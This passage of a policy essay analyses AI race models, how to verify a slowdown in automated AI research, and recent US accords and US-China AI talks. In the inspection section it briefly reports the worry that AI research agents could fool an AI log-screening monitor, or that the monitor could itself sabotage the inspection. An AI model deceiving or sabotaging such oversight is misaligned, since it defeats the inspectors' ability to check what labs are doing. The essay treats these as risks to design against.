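*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which makes a disaster 50% likely. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five teams run a 60% risk.

Surprisingly, in Armstrong and colleagues' example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. That looks like bad news for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both started to publish measures of their models' progress.

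But the teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Secrecy is the problem in this model, because a firm whose progress becomes visible only after a delay can build up a lead before its rival responds. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of secrecy allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

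The two results are compatible if developers need to share information under an agreement but sharing it without one is dangerous. Publishing a training curve shows a rival how close it is, which may only make it hurry unless it has also made a commitment. Fudenberg and Koh think embedded evaluators could help, since someone who tracks a lab's unreleased models shortens the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the level of danger decides what is stable. When it is low, firms only race. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the two-company game with C above 1. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing isn't. The boundaries are

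(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to nine tenths, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes a mutual slowdown easier to sustain, because there is less to gain by running ahead of it.

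Fudenberg and Koh make the danger depend on the most capable model, so a leader that slows reduces it at once. When the danger is high, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. This can't happen in the two-company game, where one company that continues is enough to keep the danger at its full level. In a middle case, each company that continues adds half of C, and once C is above 2, slowing is the better choice whatever the other company does. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would mostly change who leads therefore depends on where the danger comes from, and the company could defend it with evidence.

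*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint achieves. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field.

| Case in Gan's model | Share of compute on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
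|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab slows to the level of the common rule | 0.06%, and 35% for each rival | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

One lab slowing down alone produces 27% of the benefit of the common rule, partly because its rivals also slow down a little. A rule that allows capability research only 0.06% of computing power is close to a ban, so the 12-month version is a better guide to what Amodei's proposed law could do.

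Gan takes the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and some readers will find it absurdly high. Gan also assumes how hard the labs compete, setting the pull of the prize for leading at whatever level would make them spend half their computing power on research. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the common rule would require, and nearly all of that difference comes from the prize. With a starting risk of 25%, the multiple falls to about 7. These figures are good for comparing policies but poor for forecasting.

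### What inspectors would have to see

In all of these models, a joint slowdown depends on detecting when a developer hasn't slowed down. An inspector can at least check a limit on training runs by counting operations, as with the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

Automated research is much harder to count, because it consists of many small jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, or around 10²¹ operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the Californian threshold. A lab with 100,000 such chips could run an experiment of this size on less than 0.01% of them.

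Agents that do AI research are also hard to detect. An agent that plans experiments uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers, so an inspector would have to read its output to tell the two apart. It is not always clear which research a slowdown should cover either, since a technique for making a model follow instructions may also make it more capable.

For a lab that admits inspectors, three kinds of evidence would cover most of what a limit on automated research needs:

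- **Compute use.** Inspectors would need to know how much computing power goes to capability research and which models are doing it. This is the evidence that would show whether Anthropic's newest model sat out its 14 days.
- **Experiment logs.** These could show whether a person or an agent proposed an experiment, and who approved the training run. Scher suggests having an AI system screen code and logs and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. The company could also keep a signed ledger of its code, so that it can't quietly rewrite the record.
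- **Embedded evaluators.** Someone has to check that the logs are complete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and evaluators at an AI lab could do the same job. They could also talk to staff.

Scher worries that agents might fool the AI system that screens the logs, or that this system might itself sabotage the inspection.

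Secret sites are a bigger problem, and Scher considers them the hardest one. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people running a secret project will eventually want a big cluster to test or apply what they have found. If inspectors review the training code on all the big clusters, they can look for undeclared methods. This check would miss a secret site large enough to do its own training.

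For now, inspectors could also keep track of people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict research as well as chips, assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But as Scher points out, once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power. Monitoring researchers would then no longer be effective, just as recursive self-improvement became possible. However, intensively monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensively monitoring staff.

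Little of this verification is ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the easier task of checking large-scale training and deployment, in the difficult case where a government and its chip industry might cheat together. It reports that most of the technical problems had received little or no work by early 2025, and that the main grants for relevant hardware totaled $4.1 million in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the research must start early because it can't be rushed. Inspecting known labs within one country looks achievable much sooner, because the government can compel access and protect whistleblowers.

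Between countries, verification would also have to improve during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which both stop advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, but after two years it would need less than six because it would have more chips. Each side therefore has less time to respond to a breach, and deterring one takes more and more monitoring. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this extends to nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth it even at the start.

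### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among the signatories. The companies promised four layers of control over their models:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
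3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The commitments don't mention self-improvement. As reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they apply monitoring to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", along with models that hack into systems. The word "like" would let a company add automated research to the list, but nothing requires it to.

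The accord isn't a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. Gan argues that it won't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, if audits pushed every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, because the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. With the same increase and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

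The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings may turn out to be the most useful part of the accord, because the companies could also use them to discuss the pace of development, if antitrust law allows it. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days from 4 October, or until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

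A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

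Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account describes a separate session of the dialogue.

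None of these public descriptions mentions self-improvement either, and neither testing before release nor an incident channel would detect a research loop that was working well inside a lab. Negotiators could read "human control" as covering a closed loop, and the term is probably the best way to bring self-improvement into the dialogue.

In terms of the two-company game, the talks may make each side slightly more willing to believe the other would slow down. They have not yet raised the chance of catching a cheat or the penalty for cheating. Trump has made an international penalty look unlikely. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

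### Would a slowdown help the careless, or protect the leaders?

Amodei and Anthropic both worry that a slowdown would give the lead to the least careful developer. The worry is reasonable, but a leader can usually slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Followers make much of their progress by copying, so when the leader slows, they slow too. Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by copying. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. In comparison, OpenAI's summer pauses took a few weeks.

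Six of Amodei's proposed waits would use up all of that room if research stopped completely during each one. Gan also finds that some rules that make the leading country safer make the world less safe when the follower keeps racing. One is an "R&D-model lag", which appears to be much the same as Amodei's waiting period. It delays the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up using very capable models of its own. This is a good argument for slowing early and for seeking an agreement with China while the lead still exists, but a weak one against a company taking a short pause on its own.

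Other critics fear that a slowdown would mainly protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for versions of this view. Part of the fear is hard to answer, because in the race models fewer competitors mean less danger. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A government that believed these figures would have a safety reason to let the number of competitors stay small, and the leading companies would gladly make that argument.

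Gan's model also implies that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would voluntarily slow to the common pace. No incumbent would like this. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold their best ideas, and what they did publish would also inform foreign rivals. Even so, sharing findings is a way to weaken the race without shutting out newcomers.

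The two objections also conflict. A limit on only the most capable models lets smaller labs catch up, so it can't do much to entrench the leaders, but it helps any careless lab among the followers. A limit that slows every lab equally stops careless labs from gaining, but it also keeps the current leaders ahead. A cap at a fixed capability level, the same for every lab, is a reasonable compromise. Followers could catch up to that level, and careless labs would have to stop there too, provided that inspectors could tell when they had reached it.
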